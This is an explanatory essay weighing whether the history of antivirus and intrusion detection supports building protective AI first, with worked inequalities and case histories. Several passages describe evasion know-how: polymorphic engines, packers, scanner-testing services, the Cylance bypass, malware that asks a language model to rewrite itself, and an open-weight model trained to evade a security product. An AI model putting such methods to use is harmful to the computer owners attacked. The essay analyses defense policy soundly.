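# Does the history of malware defense support racing to build protective AI first?

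## The argument for building protective AI first

Protective AI is artificial intelligence built or deployed to prevent, detect or repair harm, including harm that other AI makes possible. Several AI companies, think tanks and safety writers want society to have it early. They argue that attackers will eventually get powerful AI, so defenders should get it first. They apply the argument to biological weapons, disinformation and the control of advanced AI, but people have tried something similar for longest in computer security. Companies and volunteers have built successive defenses against hostile software since the 1980s, and attackers have responded to them. In 2026 the AI developers Anthropic and OpenAI ran the first large trial with AI by giving selected defenders early access to models that find weaknesses in software.

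### From flaw to patch

Malware is software designed to act against the interests of the computer's owner. Viruses copy themselves into other programs, worms spread across networks on their own, and ransomware locks files until the victim pays. Some malware gets in when a person opens a malicious attachment, and some gets in through a flaw (also called a vulnerability), which is a mistake in software that lets someone make it do what it should not. An exploit is a program or method that uses a flaw to gain access or cause damage. A patch is a change to the software that removes the flaw.

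For 27 years, OpenBSD, an operating system known for unusually tight security, contained a flaw that let an attacker remotely crash any machine running it just by connecting to it. Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had trained but not released, found the flaw in early 2026. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company reported it to the maintainers, who had patched it by the time Anthropic described it publicly on April 7. For many other flaws that were still unpatched, Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash, a short string computed from the details, so that it could later prove what it knew without revealing those details to attackers now.

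A zero-day is a flaw that attackers know of or use before a patch exists. Anthropic uses the word more loosely, for any flaw that the software's own developers did not know about, and by that standard Mythos Preview found thousands of zero-days in a few weeks. The looser definition does not separate flaws that attackers already knew about from flaws they did not, which matters for judging what a patch achieved. Nobody can tell from the OpenBSD flaw alone whether its patch stopped attackers from using a flaw they already knew about or averted an attack that might never have come.

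A head start is the time during which defenders have a capability or knowledge that attackers lack. The case for building protective AI first depends on how long the head start lasts and what defenders do with it.

### Four premises

The argument that defenders should have protective AI first rests on four separate claims, and any one of them can be false even if the other three are true.

The main premise is that attackers will get the capability anyway, and that defenders can get it earlier. Anthropic expects abilities like those of Mythos Preview to spread soon, possibly to people with no commitment to using them safely. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, makes much the same forecast and advises every organization to find and repair its flaws before such attackers arrive. Attackers can wait for an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can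 download, run and modify) to catch up with the leaders, steal a leading model, or, if they work for a rich state, train their own. Attempts to deny them the technology tend to be only partly effective. Nouri (2025), in *To defend against malicious AI*, points to American limits on chip exports to China, which Huawei has partly overcome by wiring large numbers of weaker chips together.

The argument for building first assumes that attackers don't have the capability yet but will get it soon, and either assumption can be wrong. If attackers would otherwise have gone ten years without it, building it now may create the danger that defenders feared. If attackers already have it, defenders may still have strong reasons to want it, but being first is no longer one of them.

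The next premise, conversion, is that defenders can turn a head start into protection before it ends. Finding a flaw protects nobody until someone has checked it, written a patch that breaks nothing else and shipped it, and users have installed it. PauseAI, a group that campaigns against building the most powerful AI, writes in *Offense / Defense balance in AI safety* that this can take months, during which attackers can use the flaw. Supporters of early access worry about this too. Policy researchers writing in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, complained that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has a concrete strategy for turning model access into defensive capacity at the organizations that need it most.

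The durability premise is that the protection still works after attackers have the same capability and have adapted. Much of this depends on the offense-defense balance, which compares what attackers must spend to succeed with what defenders must spend to stop them. PauseAI thinks the balance in computer security favors attackers, who need to find only one flaw while defenders must find them all. Anthropic is more hopeful, partly because the same models can help programmers write new software with far fewer flaws. The disagreement is partly about whether defenders can eventually run out of flaws to fix. If attackers can still spend less than defenders once both technologies are mature, building protective AI first only delays the problem.

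Even a committed advocate of protective AI can doubt that its gains will last. Nouri wants Washington to fund "defensive AI" on a large scale and likens it to an immune system, but grants that the race between attackers and defenders will never end. Defensive AI may still be a good investment, but Washington would have to keep paying for it.

The last premise, about side effects, is that building the defense first does not worsen or hasten the threat by more than it protects. A model that hunts for flaws could also help attackers. Mythos Preview, for example, wrote many exploits for the flaws it found, with no human steering. A thief could copy such a model, and rivals could learn from its publicity what is possible. Attackers could also study each patch it leads to and learn where to look on machines that have not yet been updated.

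Some simple arithmetic shows how three of these premises fit together. Let H be the head start, c the time defenders need to convert it into protection, and s the time by which the defensive program itself brings attackers forward. Protection arrives in time only if

c < H − s.

In a hypothetical case, defenders have a twelve-month head start and need nine months to patch, so they finish with three months to spare. If publicity and imitation speed attackers up by four months, the head start shrinks to eight months and the patches arrive a month late, even though defenders were first and worked just as fast. The inequality covers only the day attackers arrive, and the durability premise addresses what they do over the following years.

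The argument needs all four premises, so modest doubts about each add up. Someone who gave each premise an 80 percent chance, and treated them as independent, should give the whole argument about 41 percent. The premises aren't independent, because a long lead makes it easier to convert that lead into protection. Protection also comes in degrees, so a head start that is only partly converted is still worth something. But confidence in one premise can't make up for another being false, since even a two-year lead doesn't protect a hospital that never installs the patch.

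### Three proposals under one slogan

People who say that defenders should be first may be recommending quite different things.

The narrowest proposal is to give defenders early access to a capability that already exists. Project Glasswing is the leading example. In April 2026, Anthropic decided not to make Mythos Preview generally available. Instead, it offered the model to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software, so that they could search their own code and open-source code for flaws. The company committed up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. It described the project as a step toward giving defenders a "durable advantage". In the announcement, Anthropic anticipated releasing such models widely once safeguards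 could block the most dangerous outputs. On October 6, it launched a larger program with three levels of access, which lets qualifying security professionals apply to use its most capable models.

OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber program gives qualifying defenders tiered access to a model named GPT-5.4-Cyber, and the company speaks of "controlled acceleration". The Lawfare article contrasts Anthropic's small cohort with OpenAI's broader distribution and graduated safeguards.

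Those writers had named the general strategy "differential access" in 2025. A developer shapes who can use AI with advanced cyber capabilities, so that defenders gain more than attackers do. How much the developer restricts access depends on how dangerous the capabilities are. With weak capabilities, it promotes access for everybody, perhaps by publishing the model. With riskier ones, it checks who its users are and limits what each can do. With the most dangerous, such as abilities on a par with those of a state's own hackers, it refuses access by default and admits a select few. Some defenders get help even then, because a restriction that only honest users follow would leave them facing attackers who found the same ability elsewhere. In *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*, a memo from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt call the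 two company programs important but limited in scope and want the federal government to lead a larger effort.

A second group of advocates would intervene earlier, by steering research toward protective uses. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called this principle differential technological development in *Existential Risks* (2002). Bostrom doubted that anyone could prevent the development of a feasible technology with large commercial potential. He thought people could influence how fast technologies arrive, and perhaps in what order, so they should try to slow the dangerous ones and speed up the beneficial ones, especially those that reduce other dangers. In nanotechnology, for instance, defenses should be in place before many independent powers acquire offensive capabilities. Bostrom considered technologies that help offense and defense equally to be neutral for security, unless they give a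 responsible country the lead. That exception matters a great deal for AI, because a single model often serves both offense and defense.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, added a political argument for the idea in *My techno-optimism* (2023). Buterin calls it d/acc, where "acc" is acceleration and the "d" can mean defensive, decentralized, democratic or differential. The everyday examples from computing include secure chips inside phones, browsers that isolate each application from the rest of the machine, hardened operating systems and replacements for the password. None of them requires a company to keep a dangerous model locked away. This is deliberate, because Buterin distrusts plans that give a small group extreme power and hope the group will use it wisely. The sequel, *d/acc* (2025), calls for technology that keeps people safe without assuming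 that "the good guys" are in charge.

In the sequel, Buterin wrote that the most compelling criticism came from AI safety people, who think human-level AI may be three years away and superintelligence another three years after that. They argue that this schedule leaves no time to build up defenses, so somebody must also slow the dangerous work. Buterin responded by supporting liability law and, if that proved too weak, hardware controls that could cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two. In terms of the four premises, an advocate of defensive technology conceded that the head start might be too short to turn into defenses, and he looked for a way to lengthen it.

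*AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), by Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, makes the most practical case for steering. Forethought concedes that markets will produce most useful applications without help, so deliberate effort may speed one up by a few weeks or months where demand is strong and perhaps by years where it is weak. Even a few months could matter when AI is improving fast, because they may decide whether a remedy arrives before the danger it addresses. Forethought suggests collecting training data for the task, building tests that developers can aim at, persuading whoever controls the computing power to set some aside, and removing barriers to adoption. A group can usually do these things alone, while delaying somebody else's harmful technology tends to need agreement. In an appendix, Forethought considers the side-effects premise,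 which concerns whether accelerating helpful applications would speed up AI in general.

The boldest proposal is for cautious developers to race to build the most powerful general AI before incautious ones do. Its supporters argue that if cautious developers abstain, incautious ones will probably end up with the strongest systems, but if they hurry, they may cause a catastrophe themselves. So they must move fast enough that nobody can overpower them, and slowly enough to keep their own systems safe. Once they have AI that is both powerful and safe, they can use it to patch security holes, watch for dangerous projects elsewhere and speed up safety research.

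Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy who later joined Anthropic, defends a version of this argument. In a July 2025 interview with Wiblin, Karnofsky argued that Anthropic is managing to walk a "thin line" as it races, but also said that humanity is taking far more risk than it should. Karnofsky rejects the common view that every developer wants to slow down but feels forced to race. Rivals who race because they want to will not stop when one careful company does. This supports the lead premise, but it also means that the race is partly a matter of choice.

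The three proposals are easy to mix up, and a single document sometimes makes more than one of them. Bostrom's 2002 paper recommends putting defenses first and, a paragraph later, getting superintelligence early because it would help against other risks. Anthropic announced a program of early access for defenders and argued in the same announcement that the United States and its allies must keep a decisive lead in AI. Evidence for one proposal does not automatically support the others. If six months with a flaw-finding model helped software maintainers a great deal, that would be a strong reason to share such a model with them once it existed, but a much weaker reason to hurry to build it. The side-effects premise also matters most for the race to build the most powerful AI, because there the protective technology is the same technology people fear.

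### Sorting a historical case

Anthropic does not define "durable advantage" in its announcement, and under a loose definition almost any defense would count as a success. Under a stricter one, attacks of a given kind must become rarer or costlier and stay that way for years, without defenders having to keep increasing their spending. In escalation, attackers adapt cheaply, both sides spend more, and harm does not fall. In displacement, one kind of attack declines and attackers move to another.

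Suppose an email provider introduces a filter against malicious attachments. The defense has a durable advantage if, five years later, such attachments are rare and the filter costs no more to run than it did at the start. The result is escalation if attackers learn to disguise the attachments cheaply, the provider employs a growing team to keep up, and as many customers get infected as before. It is displacement if attackers switch to sending links to infected websites, and whether anyone is better off then depends on how well the links work. Displacement can be a gain if the new attack is harder to carry out. It can also occur alongside a durable advantage, since a defense may permanently end one kind of attack while the people behind it make their living another way.

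A real case can be classified by whether defenders built the defense before or after the attack appeared, what attackers did next, and how the level of harm changed.

The question about timing is easy to neglect, but it bears directly on whether protective AI should come first. If a defense arrived ten years after an attack and nearly ended it, that would be good evidence for investing in defense but, if anything, evidence against the need to be early. The case for racing needs examples of defenses that worked better because they were ready before the attack. The question about attackers separates a durable advantage from the other two outcomes, and the answer has to cover years because nearly every defense looks good in its first months. Harm matters most and is the hardest to measure, since security products can block more attacks each year while their customers' losses also grow.

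### Limits of the evidence

Nobody can observe the same internet both with and without a given defense. While a defense spreads, the number of computers also grows, criminals find new ways to get paid, and the police make arrests, so a fall in attacks may have several causes. Rough comparisons are sometimes possible, for example between similar products that did and did not adopt the defense, but the companies that adopt early are often those that were already careful.

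Much of the data comes from security vendors, who count what their products catch. A vendor with more customers or a better detector will record more attacks even if attackers have changed nothing, and high counts help vendors sell their products. The evidence on AI has a similar weakness. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) draws on AI companies' own security analyses for the finding that criminals and state-linked groups use AI in real cyber operations. The companies are well placed to see that misuse, but they also have products to sell and reputations to protect. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers who act early may entrench measures that do not work, while those who wait for better data may leave society exposed.

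Competent spies go undetected and so don't appear in the statistics, which means a drop in recorded intrusions can show either that attackers gave up or that they got better at avoiding detection. Even the total cost of cybercrime is uncertain. Anthropic suggests around $500 billion a year and adds that the cost is hard to estimate. A defense that saved $10 billion a year would be a major success, but it would change that total by only 2 percent, too little for anyone to notice.

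## Virus scanners and the malware that adapted to them

Antivirus software is the longest test of the durability premise. Companies have sold it since the late 1980s, virus writers have been able to buy every product and study it at home, and both sides have changed their methods many times. IBM also made an early attempt at protective AI. It spent most of the 1990s building an automated defense against fast-spreading viruses, starting years before they became a problem.

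### Signatures

The first viruses to infect program files were easy to find because they copied themselves unchanged from one program to the next. *Computer Virus—Antivirus Coevolution* (Nachenberg, 1997), written by an engineer at the antivirus company Symantec, describes how scanners found them. An analyst took apart a captured virus and picked out a signature, a sequence of bytes that occurred in every copy of the virus and in no other program. The scanner searched each program on the disk for every signature on its list and raised an alarm if it found one.

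Searching whole files for hundreds of signatures was very slow on early PCs, so programmers looked for shortcuts. Most viruses attached themselves to the beginning or end of a program, and almost all were shorter than 4 kilobytes, so a scanner could skip the middle and read less than 8 kilobytes. Later scanners went to the instruction the computer would execute first, followed any jumps, and searched only the place where they ended up. These shortcuts relied on habits that virus writers could change.

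A signature keeps working for as long as it stays on the scanner's list, but only against the virus it was written for. Nobody can write one until someone has caught a sample of the virus, so it doesn't protect the first victims. The virus's author can also make the signature useless by changing a few bytes of the virus.

### Cohen's theorem

Fred Cohen, who wrote some of the first experimental viruses as a doctoral student, proved that no scanner can be perfect. Cohen (1984), in *Cure of Computer Viruses*, gave the argument in a few lines, and Cohen (1987), in *Computer Viruses*, illustrated it with a short program. Cohen defined a virus as a program that can infect other programs by modifying them to include a copy of itself, possibly an altered one. The proof works by contradiction:

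1. Suppose somebody has written a procedure D that can examine any program, always finishes, and returns "virus" if the program infects others and "not a virus" if it doesn't.
2. Write a program C that runs D on C itself.
3. Make C do nothing if D returns "virus", and infect another program if D returns "not a virus".
4. If D returns "virus", C infects nothing, so it isn't a virus. If D returns "not a virus", C infects another program, so it is one. D gets C wrong in both cases, so no procedure can do what step 1 supposed.

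Alan Turing had used the same kind of argument in the 1930s to prove that no program can always tell whether another program will eventually stop. Cohen extended the result to scanners that watch what a program does. A compiler, which turns a programmer's text into a working program, can compile a new version of itself, and by Cohen's definition that makes it a virus. Such a scanner would therefore have to tell legitimate copying from malicious copying, and Cohen showed that this leads to the same contradiction.

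Cohen proved that no scanner can check every possible program without ever missing a virus or flagging a harmless program. People often summarize the theorem as "no program can detect every virus", which is slightly wrong, because a scanner that flagged every program would catch all viruses, though nobody would use it. Real scanners can be useful despite making some errors. If a scanner wrongly flags C, it blocks a program that no customer wants to run, and if it takes too long to analyze a strange file, it can block that file too.

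The proof also doesn't address how much each side must spend. Cohen observed that some scheme can detect any particular virus, and that some virus can get around any particular scheme. In his example, a scanner looks for the line "1234567" at the start of a file, and the attacker shortens the line to "123456". This suggests that the contest will continue, but not which side will have to spend more on it. Cohen thought users might accept some false alarms and missed viruses in return for catching a large number.

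Imperfect detection can even end an outbreak. In 1993, IBM researchers led by Jeffrey Kephart applied the mathematics of epidemics to computer viruses, work that Bussa, in *The Future of Fighting Viruses*, summarizes in a history of IBM's program. A virus persists if it reaches new machines faster than people remove it from old ones, and dies out otherwise. Suppose each infected computer would pass the virus to R others before someone cleaned it, and scanners block a fraction p of those transfers. The outbreak shrinks if

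R(1 − p) < 1.

If R is 3, scanners that miss a quarter of all transfers are still good enough to make the virus die out, since 3 × 0.25 is less than 1. This also protects people who have no scanner, much as vaccination protects the unvaccinated. But this protection depends on the virus spreading from victim to victim. A criminal who sends malware directly to each target doesn't need R to exceed 1, so scanners on other people's machines do much less to protect that target.

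Cohen's experiments also gave defenders some warning, which they mostly wasted. In November 1983, he wrote a virus in eight hours and, with permission, tested it under controlled conditions on a shared university computer. In each of five trials, it gave him full control of the system in under an hour, and in under 30 minutes on average. The administrators responded by banning further security experiments, including planned additions that could have traced a virus through the system. The first widespread virus for the IBM PC appeared in 1986.

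### Viruses that changed their appearance

Once scanners could find exact copies of a virus, virus writers began encrypting the body with a different key for each infection and putting a short decryption routine in front of it. The body now looked different in every file, but the routine stayed the same, so scanners could search for it. Because the routines were small, some signatures shrank to 10 or 15 bytes, which made them more likely to match innocent programs by chance. To avoid false alarms, scanners that found a suspicious routine began trying to decrypt the body and examine it, which often worked because most virus writers used weak encryption. By 1997, Nachenberg considered ordinary encrypted viruses easy to detect.

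Polymorphic viruses were much harder to detect because they also generated a new decryption routine for every infection. In the early 1990s, a Bulgarian virus writer known as Dark Avenger released the Mutation Engine, a component that generated these routines and that much less skilled programmers could attach to their own viruses. The more complex engines could produce too many different routines for any list of signatures to cover. Antivirus companies had to write a separate detection program for each engine, which could take an expert days or months. These programs slowed the scanner down and sometimes flagged legitimate software as a virus.

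They solved this by making the virus decrypt itself. The scanner loads a suspicious program into a simulated computer, where it can do no damage, and lets it run. A polymorphic virus has to decrypt its body before it can do anything else, and the decrypted body is the same in every copy, so the scanner can search the simulated memory for an ordinary signature. According to Nachenberg, a virus writer often spent weeks or months on an elaborate mutation engine, and an analyst with this technology could add detection for it in minutes or hours.

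For a few years, then, defenders needed far less effort than attackers, because attackers had not yet bothered to change the feature that scanners relied on. Nachenberg judged the battle against current polymorphic viruses to be "under control", a judgment his employer had an interest in publishing, but he also described the technique's weaknesses. The scanner had to decide when to give up on a program that had not yet done anything suspicious. Simulating each file for five minutes would catch almost everything but make the product unbearable to use, and if the scanner stopped after a few instructions, a virus could outlast it by doing nothing for a while. Some viruses ran only on particular older processors that the simulation didn't reproduce correctly. Nachenberg warned that viruses able to resist the technique might be no harder to write than the ones it caught.

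### IBM's neural network

IBM's research laboratory wanted to catch viruses that no analyst had seen. It began with the boot sector, the 512 bytes on a disk that a PC reads as it starts up. In *Neural networks for computer virus recognition*, Tesauro, Kephart and Sorkin (1996) explained that they chose it because boot sector viruses caused nearly 90 percent of incidents, although they were only about 5 percent of known viruses. The boot sector's small, fixed size also made it much easier to analyze than programs in general.

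The researchers trained a neural network, a program that learns from labeled examples instead of following written rules. They had only several hundred boot sectors, legitimate and infected, to use as examples. Rao's magazine report on the laboratory, *The Hot Zone*, mentions a speaker at a 1995 conference who argued that neural networks could not detect viruses because there were too few examples. Gerald Tesauro got around the shortage by training the network on fragments. The team extracted three-byte sequences that were likely to occur in viruses and unlikely to occur in legitimate code, and the network learned how many demerits to give each one. A boot sector with enough demerits set off an alarm. Many of the fragments the computer chose matched ones that a human expert had already picked by hand.

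IBM added the network to its antivirus product in 1994 and shipped it to millions of users. Its researchers later estimated that the network had caught about 75 percent of new boot viruses, and that improvements had raised this to roughly 90 percent. Steve White, a manager at the laboratory, told Rao that the program had found only about half a dozen previously unknown boot viruses and produced three false positives, all of them security programs whose code resembled a virus. By that count, about a third of the boot sectors it flagged were harmless, although three mistakes across so many machines is still impressive.

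IBM's network worked, but people then stopped starting their computers from floppy disks and began emailing documents, which could carry viruses written in the macro language of Microsoft Office. Rao was already describing these macro viruses as a severe problem. The network had been trained on 512 bytes of startup code, so it couldn't detect an infected spreadsheet. It probably didn't cause this displacement, since email would have attracted virus writers anyway. The network may well have kept its advantage over boot viruses, but very few people still needed it.

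### The immune system

In its larger project, IBM tried to prepare for a threat that had not yet arrived. In 1991 its researcher David Chess imagined a network in which computers would detect new viruses, send samples to a central clearinghouse and receive a remedy with little human involvement. Kephart developed the idea in 1994, reasoning that viruses would spread far faster between connected computers than they did by floppy disk. By then, as Bussa recounts, most of the components were running in IBM's laboratory. Viruses still typically took months to spread worldwide, so monthly or quarterly updates were enough.

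The system first looked for unknown viruses on the customer's PC, using several methods. The cleverest checked whether a changed program still contained all of the original. A virus usually has to keep all the pieces of its host program so that the program works normally and the user doesn't notice the infection. IBM's software stored a fingerprint of less than 100 bytes for each program while it was clean. If a program later changed, the software tried to reassemble the original from the new version and compared the result with the fingerprint. A match meant that something had been added that could be cleanly removed, which is typical of a virus and very unusual for a legitimate update. In laboratory tests, this caught more than 99 percent of infections by viruses that left their hosts intact. The method could protect only programs that the software had fingerprinted before they were infected.

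The PC then sent the suspicious file to the company's administrator, who could check it for confidential material and forward it to IBM. IBM's analysis center ran the file alongside decoy programs and tried to get it to infect them, changing the date or operating system version if necessary. The center's computers compared the decoys before and after infection to work out how the virus attached itself and which parts of its code never changed. They then chose a signature, the stretch of 16 to 24 bytes least likely to occur in normal software, judging by a collection of about 20,000 clean programs. After testing the signature and the repair instructions on the decoys, the system sent both back to the customer. The analysis took less than two minutes for most viruses that infected program files and about five minutes for macro viruses.

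The threat arrived in March 1999, when the Melissa virus emailed itself to people in its victims' address books. MIT Technology Review's *Automated Virus Busters* (2000) reported that Symantec's analysts needed six hours to produce a remedy and that IBM's system could do it in 40 minutes. That was nine times as fast, though still much slower than two minutes. The engineers had found the traffic harder to handle than the analysis, because the number of samples arriving at an antivirus company could rise a thousandfold during an outbreak. To reduce the load, the engineers built a layer of gateways that recognized files the center had already analyzed and answered those requests without forwarding them.

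But Melissa struck before customers had the system. Symantec had agreed to use IBM's technology, and *Symantec Releases Digital Immune System* (Bekker, 1999) reported the public launch in May 1999, two months after the outbreak. IBM advertised that the system generally took minutes to get from finding a new virus to making a cure available worldwide. According to Bussa, the first commercial product to use the technology came out only in October 2000. By then ILOVEYOU, another self-mailing virus, had spread around the world in about a day. In *Virus Bulletin 2010*, a conference talk that looked back at real events of 2000 from an imagined future, White (2000) complained that antivirus companies had needed many hours to make a remedy widely available and that some had taken days to get it right.

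IBM foresaw the danger and built a working prototype early, but still missed the first two big outbreaks the system was meant for. In the earlier inequality, the head start from Kephart's 1994 paper to Melissa was about five years, and turning the work into a product took more than six. Much of the delay went into reliability, capacity and commercial arrangements, which better science would not have sped up.

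Whether the defense would last was a separate problem. According to Bussa, White and his colleagues wrote in their 1999 account of the commercial version that they still had work to do on polymorphic viruses and some kinds of macro virus. The center passed any sample it couldn't handle to a person. David Moore and colleagues reconstructed the January 2003 outbreak of the Slammer worm and found that it reached most of the vulnerable machines on the internet within about ten minutes. Even a perfectly delivered 40-minute cure would have arrived about half an hour after that. Slammer also stayed in memory, so there was no infected file to send in.

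IBM's early design nevertheless survived and became the standard way to run a scanner. As the number of malicious files grew, every large antivirus company had to collect samples from customers, analyze them automatically and send out updates within hours. This approach helped the industry keep pace but did not give defenders a lasting lead.

### Testing malware before release

During the 2000s, malware became a business, and its writers attacked the assumption that a virus run in a simulated computer would decrypt itself and expose a constant sequence. Some programs rewrote their entire bodies with each copy, so scanners had no such sequence to search for even after decryption. Many more used packers, tools that compress or encrypt a finished program and unpack it when it runs. Legitimate software companies use packers too, so scanners couldn't block every packed file. Criminals also moved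 the code that altered each copy to their own servers, which sent every visitor a newly altered file. Defenders could no longer study that code because victims never received it.

Other criminals sold a way to test malware against virus scanners. Scan4You, a service that two men ran from 2009 until American prosecutors charged them, let customers check a file against dozens of antivirus products. Legitimate scanning services share the files they receive with antivirus companies, but Scan4You promised not to. Customers could keep altering a file and checking it again until no scanner detected it. According to the US Justice Department, one customer tested malware that later stole about 40 million payment card numbers from American stores. A court sentenced one of the operators, Ruslans Bondars, to 14 years in prison in 2018.

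With services like this available to attackers, a high detection rate doesn't show that a scanner will stop a new attack. A scanner may catch 99 percent of the malware in circulation and still completely miss a particular new attack during its first hours, because the attacker released only a version that had already passed the scanner's checks.

Antivirus companies responded by moving part of the scanner to their own servers. From around 2009, Symantec and its competitors had customers' machines check with those servers how many other people had a file, when it had first appeared and who had signed it. Changing malware for each victim now made it more suspicious, because each new file had no history, unlike a popular word processor with millions of users. Attackers also can't copy the data on the servers, and testing a new file against the live service reveals it to the company. New legitimate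 software can look suspicious too, because it has no history.

Many attackers adapted by logging in with stolen passwords and using the administrative tools already on the machine, which left no malicious file to scan. The security company CrowdStrike classified 79 percent of the intrusions it detected in 2024 as free of malware, up from 40 percent in 2019. CrowdStrike sells products meant for such attacks, and its customers aren't typical of the internet, but a shift that large is hard to explain by marketing alone. It suggests that file scanning made malware less attractive to competent intruders. Because those intruders could switch methods, scanning protected their victims less than the scanners' statistics would indicate.

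Machine learning was supposed to end scanners' dependence on samples of known malware. Cylance sold a scanner whose model was trained on huge numbers of safe and malicious files and gave each new file a score. In July 2019, Adi Ashkenazy and Shahar Zini of the Australian firm Skylight Cyber published a way to bypass it. They had noticed that the product favored certain known programs, including a popular video game. When they added text from the game to malicious files, without changing what those files did, the scanner accepted them. The method worked on all ten of the most common malware programs of May 2019 and on nearly 90 percent of a larger set of 384. Cylance announced a fix within days.

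A way past a learned model can help almost all viruses at once, because the same model judges every file for every customer, whereas a way past one signature helps only one virus. Cohen pointed out in 1987 that a single ultimate virus might be possible if all users had identical defenses, so defenders should want variety. The Cylance case doesn't prove that every learned scanner has such a weakness, and this one came partly from an exception that engineers had added around the model. But the scanner had scored well in tests against malware that nobody had designed to fool it, and those tests didn't reveal the problem.

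### What the scanners achieved

Laboratory tests measure how many files a scanner recognizes, but not how often its users get infected. Fanny Lalonde Lévesque and colleagues tried to measure this in *A Clinical Study of Risk Factors Related to Malware Infections* (2013), using a design borrowed from medical trials. They set up identical Windows laptops for 50 people, with the same commercial antivirus program, and let them use the machines normally for four months. Participants came back every month so the researchers could collect records and look for infections that the scanner had missed.

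Over four months, the scanner detected malware on the laptops of 38 percent of participants. The researchers also found signs of infection that it had missed on about 20 percent. Participants who considered themselves expert with computers were at greater risk. These numbers are rough because there were only 50 participants. If 10 people in 50 have an infection, the true rate in a similar population could plausibly be anywhere from 11 to 33 percent.

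The trial lacked a group without antivirus, which would have been hard to justify to the participants. Microsoft could make a cruder comparison with data from its malware removal tool, which runs on hundreds of millions of PCs. In the second half of 2012, the tool found infections 5.5 times as often on computers without up-to-date protection as on computers with it. Some of that gap must come from the owners, since people who let their antivirus lapse may be careless in other ways, but carelessness probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

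Counts of new malware are a poor measure of harm, though their growth looks gloomy. Nachenberg recalled that only a handful of PC viruses existed around 1991, and more than 10,000 by November 1996. The German testing institute AV-TEST now registers more than 450,000 new malicious or unwanted programs every day, or about 10,000 every half hour. But these counts measure how much attackers mutate their files, which they do because of scanners. A server that alters its file for every visitor can produce a million "new" programs from one. Even in the 1990s, IBM's boot-sector figures show, a twentieth of known viruses could cause most of the trouble.

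Scanning hasn't given defenders a durable advantage in the strict sense, because they have had to keep spending more to stay where they were. It doesn't fit escalation neatly either, if unprotected computers really do fare several times worse. A supporter of antivirus can reply that a scanner attackers can always beat may still be useful, because beating it takes work each time and some attackers will decide the work isn't worth it.

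How much it makes them pay depends on two things. Let P be the cost of preparing a version that current scanners miss, and N the number of victims it reaches before they catch up. The extra cost per victim is

P / N.

If a criminal spends $500 altering and testing a program that then reaches 10,000 people, the scanners have added five cents per victim to the criminal's costs, which is too little to deter anyone. If the antivirus companies respond quickly enough to hold the number of victims to 100, the added cost is $5 each, and a scheme that earns $3 per victim loses money. The best argument for IBM's immune system is that it could make N smaller even when the virus was completely new. Packers and Scan4You reduced the numerator, P.

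The reply is much weaker for targeted attacks. An intruder who expects to extort a million dollars from one hospital can easily spend $500, or even $50,000, on getting past its scanner. Antivirus has probably been most useful in protecting ordinary users from cheap, indiscriminate malware, where small costs matter to the attacker. This benefit is substantial, but it lasts only as long as antivirus companies keep paying analysts and running servers.

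### Language models on both sides

Language models could make P very small. In November 2025 Google's threat intelligence group described PROMPTFLUX, an experimental program that requested new code from Google's Gemini model to help it avoid antivirus software. One version was meant to have the model rewrite its entire source code every hour. This is the same idea as the Mutation Engine, with a general-purpose model in place of Dark Avenger's code. PROMPTFLUX was still in development, and Google saw no evidence that it could compromise a victim's machine. Google also described malware that Russian military hackers had used against Ukraine. It got its commands from a language model instead of carrying them in its own code, where a scanner might find them.

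When malware has to call a model over the internet, the company that hosts the model can see the requests and cut them off, as Google did by disabling the accounts behind PROMPTFLUX. Attackers can avoid this, possibly at little cost, by running an open-weight model on their own computers and changing the malware before they release it. At the Black Hat security conference in August 2025, Kyle Avery of the security firm Outflank described training a small open-weight model by trial and error against Microsoft's main security product for businesses, rewarding it for programs that worked and set off no alarm. After about three months and roughly $1,500 of computing, the model's output got past the product about 8 percent of the time. At that rate, an attacker who can check the results privately needs around a dozen attempts to get one that works.

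Defenders have begun to automate the labor-intensive work of deciding whether an unfamiliar program is malicious when simpler checks are inconclusive. In August 2025 Microsoft presented Project Ire, an AI system that takes a program apart with the tools a human analyst would use and writes a report explaining its verdict. On a test set of Windows drivers, small programs that connect the operating system to hardware, it classified about 90 percent correctly. Microsoft then gave it nearly 4,000 files that its other automated systems could not classify and had left for human experts. Almost nine out of ten files that Project Ire labeled malicious were malicious, but it found only about a quarter of the malicious files in the set.

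Models have improved a great deal since both demonstrations, so Avery's 8 percent and Microsoft's quarter are better read as starting points than as estimates of what either side can do now. One advantage a system like Project Ire has over the scanners of the 1990s is that it can run on Microsoft's servers, where attackers can't get a copy to practice on. It also has the familiar limitation that somebody has to send it the file first, and by then the malware may already be running.

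## Intrusion detection and the cost of false alarms

An intruder who logs in with a stolen password may leave no malicious file for a virus scanner to find, but will usually leave other traces, such as a login at three in the morning or an accountant's computer copying the entire customer database. An intrusion detection system looks for these traces. Some systems run on a single computer and read its audit records, which log events such as someone opening a file, starting a program or mistyping a password. Others read a copy of the traffic passing through a network.

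Signature detection compares this activity with a list of known attacks, much as a virus scanner does with files, so it misses attacks that nobody has described yet. Anomaly detection learns what is normal for each user or machine and reports departures from it. Dorothy Denning, a computer scientist at the research institute SRI International, set out the standard version in *An Intrusion-Detection Model* (1987). She assumed that people who break into a system will use it abnormally. Her model therefore keeps a profile of each user, including when they log in and how much computing time their programs take, and compares new measurements with it.

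One of Denning's tests flags any measurement more than d standard deviations from the user's average. Whatever the pattern of normal use, at most 1/d² of normal measurements can fall that far out. For d = 4, the limit is 1 in 16, or 62,500 false alarms per million normal measurements, though the real rate is usually much lower.

Anomaly detection can in principle catch new attacks and employees who abuse their legitimate access. But it can also raise false alarms when innocent people change jobs, buy new laptops or work through the night before a deadline. And an attacker can change his behavior slowly enough for the system to learn to treat it as normal.

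### Axelsson's calculation

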